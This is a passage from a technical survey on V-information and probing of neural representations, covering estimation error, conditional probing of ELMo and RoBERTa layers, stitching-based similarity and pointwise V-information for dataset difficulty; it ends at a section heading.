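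Two papers also appear to contradict each other on whether V-information bounds mutual information. *LEACE* calls it a lower bound, while *Measuring Information in Text Explanations* (2023) describes it as neither a lower nor an upper bound. Each description is correct for a different choice of V. *LEACE* assumes that V contains all constant predictions, so the inequality above applies. The family of 90/10 predictions lacks the constant 50/50 prediction, and its V-information exceeds the mutual information by more than half a bit.

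Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, give a more general condition. The difference between the two cross-entropies cannot exceed the mutual information if the observer's prediction without R diverges no more from the true label frequencies than the average of the predictions with R does. An observer who can use any constant always meets this condition, because the best prediction without R matches the label frequencies exactly. The 90/10 example does not meet it, because the average of the predictions with R is exactly 50/50, while the prediction without R has a divergence of 0.737 bits.

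V-information also gives researchers a way to compare representations. If they use the same family of probes for both representations, and the trained probes are close to the best in that family, the difference between the two lower bounds estimates the difference in V-information, though it is weak evidence about the difference in mutual information. So when probes do better on one layer than another, as is common, the result can mean that the layers differ in V-information, even if both contain everything in the input.

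V-information also gives a meaning to the negative gains that Pimentel and colleagues found for BERT over fastText, which are impossible as differences in mutual information. Hewitt and colleagues point out that subtracting a baseline's score in this way estimates a difference in V-information, which can be negative. The probe may be unable to do the computation needed to recover the word from a contextual vector, whereas fastText's vectors don't require that computation. A shortage of training data could also explain the negative gains, because V-information assumes the best decoder in V and a trained probe may be far from it.

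## Estimating V-information from finite data

The definition of V-information assumes the true distribution and the best decoders in V, but a researcher has only a sample of labelled examples and whatever decoders come out of training. The standard procedure, which Ethayarajh and colleagues give for text classifiers, uses two decoders from V:

1. Train one decoder to predict Y from R.
2. Replace every input with ∅ and train another decoder on the same labels. It can learn only how common each label is.
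3. Compute the cross-entropy of both decoders on held-out examples from the same distribution.
4. Subtract the cross-entropy with the input from the cross-entropy without it.

Researchers don't need to train the second decoder to estimate H_V(Y) if V contains every constant prediction, because H_V(Y) then equals the label entropy. *Observer-Usable Information as a Task-specific Image Quality Metric* (2025) rates images by how much information a neural network can extract from them for a diagnosis, and it computes the label entropy directly from the dataset.

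In *Measuring Pointwise V-Usable Information In-Context-ly*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023) avoided training by giving a language model a few solved examples in its prompt. Their estimates hardly changed when they used different examples. This suggests the estimates have little noise, but a prompted model could still be consistently far from the best decoder.

### A guarantee from learning theory

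Xu and colleagues proved a limit on the error of a slightly different estimate. It uses no held-out data. Instead, it takes the lowest cross-entropy that any decoder in V reaches on the sample itself, once with R and once without, and subtracts. Suppose every log-probability that a decoder in V assigns lies between −B and B. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the estimate from N examples is then within

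4 × (Rademacher complexity) + 2B × √( 2 ln(1/δ) / N )

of the true V-information, in nats. The second term reflects the luck of the draw.

Rademacher complexity measures how well a family can fit noise. Each example is marked +1 or −1 by coin toss, and each decoder in V is scored by the absolute value of the average product of its log-probabilities and these marks. The complexity is the highest score in V, averaged over coin tosses and samples. A small or rigid family seldom contains a decoder that matches the marks well, and its complexity typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

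A family that can memorise every example, however, can assign very low probability to the labels of all examples marked +1 and high probability to the rest. Its complexity therefore stays near B/2 regardless of sample size, which makes the first term about 2B. For discrete labels, V-information cannot exceed B, so the guarantee is worthless. V-information is easier to estimate with smaller families because they have fewer ways to fit noise, but changing the family also changes the quantity being estimated.

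Xu and colleagues work out one case in full. The decoders predict a normal distribution with variance 1 in every direction and mean Wr + b, where the matrix (W, b) has norm at most 1. If r and y have lengths of at most k_r and k_y, the error is at most

M / √(4N) × ( 1 + 4√(2 ln(1/δ)) ), where M = (k_r + k_y)² + ln 2π.

With both lengths at most 1, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, M is 5.84 and the limit is

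5.84 / 200 × (1 + 4 × 2.45) = 0.31 nats,

or 0.45 bits, with probability at least 0.9. The printed formula seems to contain a slip. Putting the proof's own intermediate results into the general theorem gives 4 instead of 1 inside the bracket, which raises the limit to 0.40 nats (0.58 bits).

Even the smaller figure is very loose. In this family, V-information is half the variance that R explains, and a vector of length at most 1 has a variance of at most 1, so we know before collecting any data that the true value lies between 0 and 0.5 nats. The differences that interest researchers are much smaller than the limit. BERT's estimated gain over fastText for English parts of speech was 0.16 bits. In SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that shuffling the words in SNLI reduced the information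 usable by BERT by 0.06 to 0.09 bits, depending on the label. Guaranteeing an error below 0.05 bits would take about 826,000 examples by the printed formula, and most probing families are harder to estimate than this one.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) used a similar bound in *On the data requirements of probing* to recommend dataset sizes. Common probing datasets range from hundreds of examples to more than 100,000. They calculated that 40,000 training examples would bring the accuracy of a linear probe on 4,096-dimensional vectors within 0.05 of the best possible. However, they miscounted the possible probes. Such a probe has 4,097 weights, each of which can take 2³² values, so there are (2³²)⁴⁰⁹⁷ possible probes, not 2³² × 4,097. With the correct count, the same formula gives about 73 million examples. Their recommended sizes were still large enough to detect real differences in their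 experiments, so the advice may be sensible even though the theory does not guarantee it.

### Three sources of error

The theorem covers the best fit to a sample, whereas most studies report cross-entropy on held-out data. For the held-out estimate,

estimate = I_V(R → Y) − (excess loss with R) + (excess loss without R) + sampling noise.

Excess loss is the amount by which a trained decoder's expected cross-entropy exceeds the V-entropy. It is never negative, and without R it is usually tiny, because label frequencies are easy to learn. Three things can go wrong with the decoder that receives R:

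| Source of error | Effect on the held-out estimate | Typical sign |
|---|---|---|
| The optimizer misses the best decoder in V | Too low | Training loss is high too |
| The probe overfits | Too low | Training loss is far below test loss |
| The test set is finite | Too high or too low | Large standard error |

Overfitting has the opposite effect if the researcher scores the probe on its training data. For discrete variables and unrestricted decoders, this is the downward bias of plug-in entropy estimates. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) proves that the average shortfall in conditional entropy never increases with sample size. Researchers can subtract the leading term of the bias, as *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) does when it estimates mutual information, but neural probes have no comparably simple correction.

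If a model with p free parameters can represent the true probabilities, a textbook approximation is that fitting it to N examples makes the training loss too low by about p/(2N) nats on average, and the held-out loss too high by the same amount. A linear probe that separates two labels using BERT's 768-dimensional vectors has 769 parameters, so with 10,000 training examples each error is about 0.055 bits.

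Training on growing portions of the data shows whether more examples would help. Ethayarajh and colleagues did this for BERT on SNLI and found that 80% of the training set gave the same estimate, on average, as all of it. A plateau like this suggests that data is not the limiting factor, though the optimizer could still be missing a better decoder. (Some later measures treat the speed at which such a curve rises as the quantity of interest.)

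To account for sampling noise that the two decoders share, researchers can compute a standard error from the differences between the two losses on each test example.

### When a linear probe has no best weights

A linear probe's cross-entropy is a convex function of its weights, so an optimizer can't get stuck in a false minimum, but there may be no minimum at all. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *RAPTOR* that studies of large language models often have about as many dimensions as labelled examples, or more. A linear probe can then often separate the training labels perfectly, so its training loss keeps falling as its weights grow.

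Held-out loss can rise as a probe's weights grow during training, even if its predicted labels don't change. Suppose a two-label probe misclassifies a test example, giving the correct label log-odds of −2, for a loss of 3.1 bits. Multiplying all the weights by ten changes no predicted labels but raises the loss on this example to 28.9 bits. In a test set of 100 examples, that one mistake then adds 0.29 bits to the average loss. The V-information estimate therefore depends on when training stopped.

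A ridge penalty, which adds a multiple of the squared weights to the loss, restores a finite optimum. Across six instruction-tuned models and six datasets, Gao and colleagues found that tuning the penalty's strength for each layer raised accuracy, averaged over layers, by 3.5 percentage points compared with a fixed rule. For Llama-3.1-8B on a hate-speech dataset, the difference was 7.4 points (75.0% against 67.6%). They chose the penalty by validation accuracy, which suited their purpose, but validation cross-entropy is better for estimating V-information because accuracy does not reflect how large the weights are.

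### Ten epochs on SNLI

Ethayarajh and colleagues also fine-tuned four language models (BERT, the smaller DistilBERT, BART and GPT-2 Small) on SNLI for ten epochs, or passes through the training data. During training, they estimated V-information and measured accuracy on the test set.

The four models had similar estimates for the first three epochs. The estimates then diverged and fell, and every model's estimate was at its lowest by the tenth epoch, although test accuracy had declined only slightly from its peak. Ethayarajh and colleagues explain that the models become less certain of the correct label long before they start choosing a wrong one. Growing confidence in answers that were already wrong would also lower the estimates without changing accuracy.

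Overconfidence can lower V-information estimates on a three-label task like SNLI, as it did in the earlier two-label example. Suppose the labels are equally common and a classifier is right 90% of the time. It gives its chosen label the stated probability and splits the rest evenly between the other two.

| Probability on the chosen label | Accuracy | Estimated V-information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 90% | 1.02 bits |
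| 0.99 | 90% | 0.81 bits |
| 0.999 | 90% | 0.49 bits |

More than half of the estimate disappears without a single prediction changing.

The true V-information stayed constant during those ten epochs because the family and the distribution did not change. Only the trained decoders changed, moving away from the best ones. A researcher who kept the last epoch would underestimate V-information and might mistake differences in overfitting for differences between models. Berta and colleagues suggest choosing the epoch with the lowest validation cross-entropy after temperature scaling, which should reduce this error. For a linear softmax probe, this scaling leaves the family V unchanged, because dividing all the scores by a constant gives another linear softmax probe.

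### What a study has to report

Another group can reproduce an estimate only if it knows which quantity the researchers estimated and how they approximated it. Calling V "a linear probe" is incomplete because the family may also limit the size of the weights, as it does in Xu and colleagues' worked example. A ridge penalty can serve as such a limit, or it can just be a way to find good weights in the unlimited family. Readers need to know which the researchers intended, how strong the penalty was and how they chose it. They also need the sizes of the training, validation and test sets, the stopping rule and the spread over repeated runs.

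The entropy term without input can be estimated with a trained null model or set to the label entropy, and some studies leave it out. *Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement* (2025) tracks information through the layers of Llama and other models by plotting only the negative of the conditional V-entropy. This works for comparing layers, because the omitted term is the same for all of them, but not for comparing tasks whose labels have different entropies.

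Units also cause avoidable confusion. A value of 0.31 could be in nats or bits, and some studies report a gain in R² as V-information. *When Does Text Inform?* (Andrews and Mengaldo, 2026) does this when comparing six estimators of how much written notes help to forecast a time series. Most of the other estimators target mutual information. On real datasets, where the text added little, the V-information estimates stayed stable, while some mutual information estimates became negative or inflated.

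Andrews and Mengaldo recommend running the same estimator on a misaligned copy of the data and comparing the results. When they gave the forecaster notes from the wrong dates, most estimators detected no significant loss of information. The notes were informative about the general topic but not about the dates they were attached to. A probing study can similarly shuffle the vectors among the examples. The true V-information is then zero, so an average estimate below zero over repeated shuffles shows how much overfitting lowers the estimate.

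Finally, the estimate depends on the distribution of the data. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained transformers to combine the results of several simulated studies and probed them for the total weight that the studies should receive. When the studies became noisier, the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40. Most of this drop came from the data rather than the representation, because the highest R² that any decoder could have reached from the model's input also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47.

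## Conditional probing for information beyond a baseline

Suppose a layer encoded a word's part of speech only when it differed from that word's most common part of speech. For *record*, usually a noun, the vector would mark a verb in "they record songs" and be zero in "a new record". The layer would contain exactly the part-of-speech information that can't be looked up in a dictionary. Yet a probe would do much worse on it than on plain word embeddings, because most words usually appear as their most common part of speech. This problem motivated Hewitt and colleagues' 2021 work.

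For example, suppose there are only nouns and verbs, and every word has its usual tag 90% of the time. Half of all tokens belong to words that are usually nouns (b = 1) and half to words that are usually verbs (b = −1). The layer produces r = 1 for an unexpected noun, r = −1 for an unexpected verb and r = 0 otherwise.

| Input to a linear probe | Accuracy | Lowest cross-entropy | V-information |
|---|---|---|---|
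| none | 50% | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| b | 90% | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| r | 55% | 0.900 | 0.100 |
| b and r | 100% | 0 | 1 |

Adding r to a probe that already has b gains 0.469 bits, which is all the uncertainty that b leaves. Subtracting the score for b from the score for r instead gives −0.431 bits, which makes the layer seem to add nothing to b.

Hewitt and colleagues call the subtraction of two separate scores baselined probing. With B for the baseline and R for the representation, it estimates

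H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | R) = I_V(R → Y) − I_V(B → Y).

Their alternative, conditional probing, also trains two probes but gives B to both. One receives [B;R], the two vectors joined end to end. The other receives [B;0], with zeros in place of R. (Any constant would do, and so would a probe on B alone.) The difference between their cross-entropies estimates the conditional V-information:

I_V(R → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, R).

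Hewitt's *Conditional Probing and Usable Information* gives an example in which a representation scores 50 percentage points below the baseline under baselined probing but 25 points above it under conditional probing.

The conditional value minus the baselined value is H_V(Y | R) − H_V(Y | B, R), the information that B adds to R. This difference can't be negative, so exact baselined values never exceed conditional ones. With perfect probes, the two methods would give the same gain over a control function, because the control is a function of R and adds no information to it.

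### Decoders with several inputs

Xu and colleagues defined V-information for a single input, which they replace with the symbol ∅ when the observer knows nothing. With two inputs, either could be missing, so optional ignorance would need a separate condition for each combination. Each further input doubles the number of combinations.

Hewitt and colleagues therefore dropped ∅. In their multivariable version, every decoder in V takes all the inputs, and those the observer doesn't know stay fixed at a constant a. If C is the set of known inputs,

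H_V(Y | C) = inf E[−log₂ f(c, a)[y]],

where the infimum runs over all decoders f in V, and f(c, a)[y] is the probability that f gives to y.

Optional ignorance now works as follows. Take any decoder in V and fix its unknown inputs at some values, so that its predictions depend only on the known ones. V must also contain a decoder that makes those same predictions whatever values the unknown inputs take. The choice of a then makes no difference. (The printed formula allows a different replacement decoder for each value of the known inputs. This is weaker than the explanation that accompanies it, and too weak for the proof that conditional V-information is never negative.)

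Linear probes and networks with a trainable first layer still meet the condition because they can set an input's weights to zero. A network with a random, frozen first layer doesn't meet it, because that layer mixes the inputs before any trainable weight applies.

Conditional V-information is never negative, and it is zero if R is independent of B and Y taken together. Independence from Y alone does not guarantee that it is zero. Suppose r in the example is instead a flag that is 1 for any unexpected tag and 0 otherwise. The flag by itself carries no information about the tag, because nouns and verbs are unexpected equally often. Together with b, it determines the tag, and a decoder without limits would gain 0.469 bits.

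A linear probe gains nothing from this flag, even when it also receives b. The flag should make "noun" less likely for words that are usually nouns and more likely for words that are usually verbs, but a linear probe must give the flag the same weight in both cases. Because the two groups are symmetric, the best weight is zero. Concatenating the vectors lets a linear probe add the evidence from B and R, but it can't make the effect of R depend on B.

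### Splitting information between predictors

The information that B and R provide together is the sum of what B provides and what R adds. To see this, subtract and add the same term:

I_V(B, R → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | B, R)

= [H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | B)] + [H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, R)]

= I_V(B → Y) + I_V(R → Y | B).

Each additional input adds another bracketed term, and all the entropies in the middle cancel. This chain rule does not conflict with Xu and colleagues' warning that V-entropy lacks one, because they meant dividing up the uncertainty about several predicted variables. Here Y stays the same and only the predictors change.

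The split depends on which variable comes first. In the noun and verb example, the total of 1 bit is 0.531 from b plus 0.469 from r if b comes first, or 0.100 from r plus 0.900 from b if r comes first. The terms cancel only if every entropy uses the same V, so a researcher can't interpret the difference between the results of a small probe on B and a much deeper one on [B;R] as conditional V-information.

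Conditional mutual information is always zero when R is a function of B, since anyone who has B can compute R. Conditional V-information can still be nonzero, because the probe may be unable to compute R from B. In the exclusive-or example, if B is the pair of bits and R is their product, adding R gives a linear probe the full bit of information about the label.

A positive result from conditional probing can reflect new information, easier access to information already in the baseline, or both. Suppose B is a word's context-free embedding and R is the same word's vector from a deeper layer. R may help because it contains information about neighbouring words, or because the network has re-encoded the word itself so that a linear probe can find its usual tag more easily.

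A one-hot baseline, with a separate coordinate for each word, would in principle remove the ambiguity. A linear softmax probe can learn any tag frequencies for each word from a one-hot vector, so anything R adds must come from the context. However, the probe learns nothing about words missing from its training data.

### ELMo's two contextual layers

In 2019, Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, which has a context-free input layer and two contextual layers. Their linear probe predicted part of speech slightly more accurately from the first contextual layer (97.2%) than from the second (96.6%). But the second layer had higher selectivity (31.4 points to 26.0), which is the accuracy on real tags minus the accuracy on random control tags. Hewitt and Liang suspected that word identity was easier to read from the first layer, which would help a probe predict both kinds of tag.

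Conditioning on the input layer tests this suspicion, because making the word itself readable then no longer raises a layer's score. Hewitt and colleagues used linear softmax probes to predict five properties of English text. Two were versions of part of speech, one with 17 coarse tags and one with finer English-specific tags. The others were the dependency label of each word, named entities (such as people and places) and the sentiment of a whole sentence. For dependency labels, the probe received only the word's own vector, whereas Pimentel and colleagues had also supplied the vector of the word it depends on.

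| Property | Baselined: first layer, second layer | Conditional: first layer, second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, coarse | 0.20, 0.16 bits | 0.22, 0.20 bits |
| Part of speech, fine | 0.20, 0.16 | 0.21, 0.20 |
| Dependency label | 0.99, 0.81 | 1.00, 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24, 0.23 | 0.25, 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18, 0.13 | 0.17, 0.13 |

For coarse tags, the gap between the layers shrinks from 0.04 to 0.02 bits. The suspected cause, easier access to the word, therefore explains about half of the first layer's lead, but the layer also keeps a small advantage in information that the input layer doesn't provide.

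### RoBERTa, layer by layer

RoBERTa is a close relative of BERT from 2019, and the version in this study has an input layer and twelve contextual ones. Hewitt and colleagues published the cross-entropy of every probe, so both kinds of value follow by subtraction. For coarse part of speech, the probe on the input layer reached 0.336 bits, the probe on layer 4 reached 0.117, and the probe on layer 12 reached 0.161. The baselined values are

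layer 4: 0.336 − 0.117 = 0.219 bits,

layer 12: 0.336 − 0.161 = 0.175 bits.

A probe that also received the input layer reached 0.109 bits with layer 4 and 0.116 with layer 12. Its point of comparison is a probe that received the input layer twice, which reached 0.335. The conditional values are

layer 4: 0.335 − 0.109 = 0.226 bits,

layer 12: 0.335 − 0.116 = 0.219 bits.

Between layers 4 and 12, the baselined value falls by a fifth, but the conditional value falls by only 3%. From layer 3 to layer 11, the conditional value stays between 0.224 and 0.227 bits. Earlier studies had concluded that part-of-speech information decays in the later layers, but the information lost is mostly what the word alone provides. Giving the probe the input layer as well lowers its cross-entropy by 0.008 bits at layer 4 and by 0.045 bits at layer 12.

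Sentiment peaks later than the other properties, so the table compares layer 7 with layer 12 for sentiment and layer 4 with layer 12 for the rest.

| Property | Baselined value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, coarse | 0.219 → 0.175 bits | 0.226 → 0.219 bits |
| Part of speech, fine | 0.212 → 0.162 | 0.219 → 0.213 |
| Dependency label | 0.841 → 0.722 | 0.873 → 0.784 |
| Named entities | 0.224 → 0.200 | 0.227 → 0.206 |
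| Sentiment | 0.181 → 0.060 | 0.188 → 0.076 |

For dependency labels, conditioning reduces the drop from 0.119 to 0.089 bits, a much weaker effect than for part of speech. For named entities and sentiment, it changes very little. Information about these three properties becomes harder for a linear probe to extract in RoBERTa's last layers, even when the probe also receives the input layer.

The part-of-speech result would have been easy to overlook if measured only by accuracy. Between layers 4 and 12, accuracy falls from 97.6% to 96.9% without the input layer and from 97.7% to 97.5% with it.

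### Estimating the error from impossible results

A probe given two layers can always ignore one of them, so its lowest possible cross-entropy is no higher than that of a probe given only one. In two cases, however, the trained probe given two layers had the higher cross-entropy. For sentiment at layer 4, it reached 0.549 bits, compared with 0.545 for the probe given one layer. For named entities at layer 8, it reached 0.171 bits, compared with 0.168. Either training did not find the best weights or the larger probe overfitted, and the evaluation data added some noise.

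The probe that received the input layer twice provides another check. A second copy doesn't let a linear probe make any new predictions, so the V-entropies with one copy and with two are identical. The measured cross-entropies differ by 0.004 bits for sentiment (0.643 with one copy, 0.639 with two) and by at most 0.002 bits for the other properties.

Based on these checks, the error is roughly 0.004 bits or more. It may well be larger elsewhere, since a shortfall produces an impossible result only when it exceeds the additional layer's true contribution. The contrast for part of speech is reliable because the baselined value drops by 0.044 bits and the conditional value by only 0.007. It is much less certain that the conditional value falls at all between layers 4 and 12. For named entities, the two drops differ by 0.003 bits, which is too little to interpret.

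### Baselines from outside the network

The baseline can be something other than a layer of the same network. *REV* (2022) uses conditional V-information to evaluate the explanations that accompany a model's answers, so an explanation scores low if it predicts the answer without adding anything new.

A similar comparison tests whether hidden states help detect a language model's mistakes. Probes can often distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, but the output may contain some of the same evidence. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) built a baseline from the prompt, the answer's text and form, the probabilities of its tokens and the agreement between repeated samples. They trained a classifier on each kind of evidence and combined the scores, then added the score of a hidden-state probe and measured the rise in AUROC.

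They tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on cybersecurity questions. When the models had to recall an identifier for a technique or a weakness, adding hidden states to the baseline raised AUROC by 0.002 for Qwen and 0.004 for Llama. On multiple-choice questions, the gains were 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama. Llama's gain fell to 0.039 when the baseline also included the full text of the response. The hidden-state probe alone performed better on the recall task than on the multiple-choice questions, even though it added less to the baseline there.

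This is because the baseline was already nearly perfect on the recall task. An answer counted as wrong if it contained an identifier that didn't exist, and for Qwen the identifier alone gave an AUROC of 0.983, so more evidence could have added at most 0.017. The method also limits what hidden states can contribute, because it reduces them to one score before combining them with the other evidence. The final classifier therefore can't use the text to interpret individual directions in the hidden state.

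### Floors and ceilings for probe scores

A small conditional gain can mean that the representation adds little, or that there was little left to add. Garg's *How High Is 0.6?*, from October 2026, separates the two with a pair of reference points. The floor is the highest R² that any decoder could reach from a restricted part of the input, B. The ceiling is the same for the full input X:

floor = 1 − E[Var(Y | B)] / Var(Y),

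ceiling = 1 − E[Var(Y | X)] / Var(Y).

Garg calls the difference headroom and reports how much of it a probe recovers:

recovered share = (probe's R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

In the experiment with simulated studies, each study reported an estimate and its sampling variance. The right total weight depended on the sampling variances and on how much the true effects varied between studies, which the transformer had to infer. Garg used the sampling variances as the baseline B and asked what information the hidden states contained beyond them.

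| | Floor | Ceiling | Probe's R² | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 78% |
| Noisier studies | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 82% |

Headroom shrank here mostly because the ceiling fell: the input no longer revealed what the model would need to infer. Headroom can also shrink because the floor rises, which happens when the simple inputs come to nearly determine the property on their own.

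Garg also ran conditional probing with linear decoders on the same data. The gain in R² from adding the hidden states to B fell from 0.58 to 0.31, but a linear decoder's headroom fell by about the same proportion, from 0.62 to 0.33, so the recovered share stayed at 95%. The smaller gain therefore doesn't imply that the representation had become half as good.

This share is higher than the 78% and 82% in the table because it is measured against what a linear decoder can extract from input features that Garg chose, while the table's shares are measured against the exact optimum for an unlimited decoder. Comparing a limited probe with that optimum also mixes the two accounts of information. If the representation is lossless, an unlimited probe would reach the optimum, so any shortfall reflects the probe's limits. A recovered share of 78% therefore doesn't imply that the transformer discarded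 the other 22%.

Nobody can compute the ceiling exactly for language models trained on text. Garg set it to 1 and estimated floors for several published probes from short sequences of letters or words in the input. The table compares these floors with the scores of Gurnee and Tegmark's probes for the locations of named places, Marks and Tegmark's for the truth of statements, and Chen and colleagues' for a user's age. The first three rows give two probe scores, one for each size of Llama-2 tested.

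| Property | Score | Floor from wording | Published probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of places worldwide | R² | 0.61 | 0.88, 0.91 |
| Coordinates of places in New York City | R² | 0.33 | 0.22, 0.36 |
| Truth of translations, after training on number comparisons | accuracy | 0.49 | 0.97, 0.97 |
| User's age | accuracy | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Probes predict world coordinates, and transfer from numbers to translations, much better than the wording alone would allow. In New York, spelling predicts location about as well as the probes do, since some names contain boroughs or numbers. Language models told to play users of a given age wrote the conversations for the age probe, so the wording reveals the age. The probe's 98% accuracy therefore doesn't establish whether Llama-2 represents its user's age.

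These floors measure what a modest decoder can learn from the wording and the probe's own training examples, so they are closer to V-information than to mutual information. A better text classifier would raise them. They are not limits on information, because a full set of letter sequences contains practically everything in the input, and a decoder with unlimited knowledge could look up each city's coordinates.

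Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello, shows how much a conditional result depends on the probe. Discs in the game change colour when the opponent surrounds them. Garg's baseline recorded who had placed each disc, but not these flips. When the labels were black, white and empty, adding the hidden states to a linear probe lowered its accuracy by 0.001. When the labels were empty and, from the perspective of the player about to move, "mine" and "theirs", adding them raised accuracy by 0.180, from 0.808 to 0.989.

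The second result indicates that the network tracks flips, although the first alone suggests that it doesn't. Whether a disc is black depends on whether it belongs to the player about to move and on which colour that player has. This is another exclusive-or, so a linear probe can't combine the two facts, even if both are easy to read. A non-linear probe did better on the black and white labels, with an accuracy of 0.89 against a floor of 0.80.

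### Conditional information as a measure of similarity

Conditional V-information also offers a way to define when two representations are equivalent for a task. Almudévar and Ortega proposed in January 2026 that R₁ and R₂ are functionally similar if neither adds anything to the other:

I_V(R₂ → Y | R₁) = I_V(R₁ → Y | R₂) = 0.

They connect this definition to stitching, an existing method for comparing networks. The researcher trains a small map, the stitcher, to turn R₁ into a substitute for R₂, then feeds the result to the part of the second network that normally receives R₂. If the network predicts as well as before, R₁ can replace R₂. Almudévar and Ortega proved that, for a suitable V,

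I_V(R₂ → Y | R₁) = max(0, stitched cross-entropy − original cross-entropy).

The decoders in this V use either R₁ or R₂, never both. Stitching is therefore closer to baselined probing, with negative values set to zero, than to a probe on the joined vectors. Suppose Y is a fair bit, R₁ reveals it for half of the inputs, and R₂ reveals it for the other half. Each representation leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty, so each can replace the other without loss, and they count as similar under stitching. A linear probe on [R₁;R₂] would gain 0.5 bits from either one given the other.

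Across their 12,459 pairs of layers from image models, stitching often worked much better in one direction than in the other, so they recommend testing both directions and taking the lower score. They also took networks trained to sort images into 100 classes and compared their similarity on those classes and on 20 broader groups made by merging them. Similarity was almost always at least as high on the broader groups, so two networks can differ on details that don't matter for the coarser task. They attribute the rare exceptions to noise in training.

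To measure similarity without a particular task, they use their R² score for reconstructing one representation from the other, again taking the lower score of the two directions. They derive this score from I_V(X → R₂ | R₁) by arguing that the input X leaves no uncertainty about R₂. That holds for unrestricted decoders, but a linear decoder generally can't compute a network's layers from its input. For the restricted families in their experiments, the reconstruction error is therefore not exactly conditional V-information.

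The score still agrees well with some popular similarity measures. When the maps were limited to approximate rotations and uniform scaling, it explained 94% of the variance in centred kernel alignment, which compares how similar pairs of inputs are in each representation. It explained 91% for representational similarity analysis, which ranks the distances between inputs, and 65% for SVCCA, which discards the weaker directions of each representation before comparing them. This comparison covered only simple fully connected networks, and none of the experiments included transformers.

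When two layers could reconstruct each other almost perfectly, stitching between them nearly always preserved at least 95% of the original accuracy. But many pairs of layers were interchangeable for classifying images even though neither could reconstruct the other well.

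## Pointwise V-information, dataset difficulty and annotation artifacts

Researchers often judge how hard a dataset is by how far the best models fall short of human performance, but that gap doesn't show which examples are hard, or why. Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed V-information as an alternative. They replaced the representation R with the raw input X, and defined V as the set of models that fine-tuning a language model such as BERT (training it further on one task) can produce. A dataset is hard for V if its inputs contain little information that V can use to predict the labels.

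By this measure, SNLI is easier for BERT than MultiNLI, which has the same task but takes its sentence pairs from more varied genres. BERT extracts about 1.19 bits from SNLI, out of the 1.585 bits of entropy in three equally common labels. CoLA, a set of sentences labelled "grammatical" or "ungrammatical", has less usable information than either, and Ethayarajh and colleagues concluded that it seems to be harder.

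The comparison with CoLA is not quite fair because about 70% of its sentences are labeled "grammatical", so its label entropy is only about 0.88 bits. Even a perfect classifier would yield less V-information on CoLA than BERT does on SNLI. Comparisons of V-information across datasets therefore work best when the label entropies are similar, as they are for SNLI and MultiNLI.

### Scoring a single example

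V-information is an average over examples, so each example has its own share. Ethayarajh and colleagues call this share pointwise V-information, or PVI:

PVI(x → y) = log₂ q₁(y | x) − log₂ q₀(y | ∅).

Here q₁ is the best decoder in V with the input, and q₀ is the best one without it. If both gave the true probabilities, pointwise V-information would equal pointwise mutual information, an older measure that averages to mutual information just as pointwise V-information averages to V-information. The usual two-model recipe already produces both decoders, so the only extra step is to subtract q₀'s log-probability for the correct label from q₁'s on each held-out example before averaging.

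Cross-validation gives every example in a dataset a held-out score. *The Gray Area* (2026), a study of disagreement among Reddit moderators, divides the comments into five parts and scores each part with a model trained on the other four.

Suppose there are three equally common labels, so that q₀ gives each a probability of 1/3. If q₁ gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, then

PVI = log₂ 0.9 + log₂ 3 = −0.15 + 1.58 = 1.43 bits.

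If q₁ gives it only 0.05,

PVI = log₂ 0.05 + log₂ 3 = −4.32 + 1.58 = −2.74 bits.

The second example has a negative PVI because the model would have done better without the input. V-information itself can't be negative, even when many examples have negative PVI. No example here can score above 1.585 bits, but there is no lower limit. The lowest score in the SNLI test set is −9.97 bits, enough to cancel out eight average examples. BERT gave that example's annotated label a probability of about 1 in 3,000.

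### Where errors begin

Examples that BERT classified correctly had much higher PVIs than those it got wrong. The gap between the averages was 3.03 bits for SNLI, 2.87 for MultiNLI and 2.45 for CoLA. In all three datasets, errors began to appear at about 0.5 bits. Ethayarajh and colleagues thought accuracy could not have revealed this pattern, because the datasets have different labels.

Much of the pattern follows from arithmetic. With three equally common labels, a PVI above log₂ 3 − 1 = 0.585 means that the correct label has a probability above 1/2, so the prediction must be correct. A PVI below zero means that the correct label has a probability below 1/3. Some other label must then have more than 1/3, so the prediction must be wrong. Labels in SNLI and MultiNLI are roughly balanced, so no model can misclassify an example whose PVI is much above 0.585 bits.

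The limits change with the number of labels and their frequencies:

| Task | Always wrong below | Always right above |
|---|---|---|
| Three equally common labels | 0 bits | 0.585 bits |
| Two equally common labels | 0 | 0 |
| Ten equally common labels | 0 | 2.32 |
| Two labels, correct one has a 70% share | −0.49 | −0.49 |
| Two labels, correct one has a 30% share | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The last two rows roughly describe CoLA. BERT can classify a grammatical sentence correctly with a PVI of −0.4 and misclassify an ungrammatical one with a PVI of 0.7. A cut-off of 0.5 bits would therefore be wrong for both kinds of sentence, and it has no special meaning for other tasks.

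Label frequencies also distort the ranking of examples. In CoLA, a grammatical sentence that BERT classifies correctly with complete certainty scores 0.51 bits. An ungrammatical one scores 0.74 even if BERT gives both labels the same probability. PVI measures how much the input raises the probability of the correct label, and that probability can't rise much if the label was already likely.

### Stable scores and wrong labels

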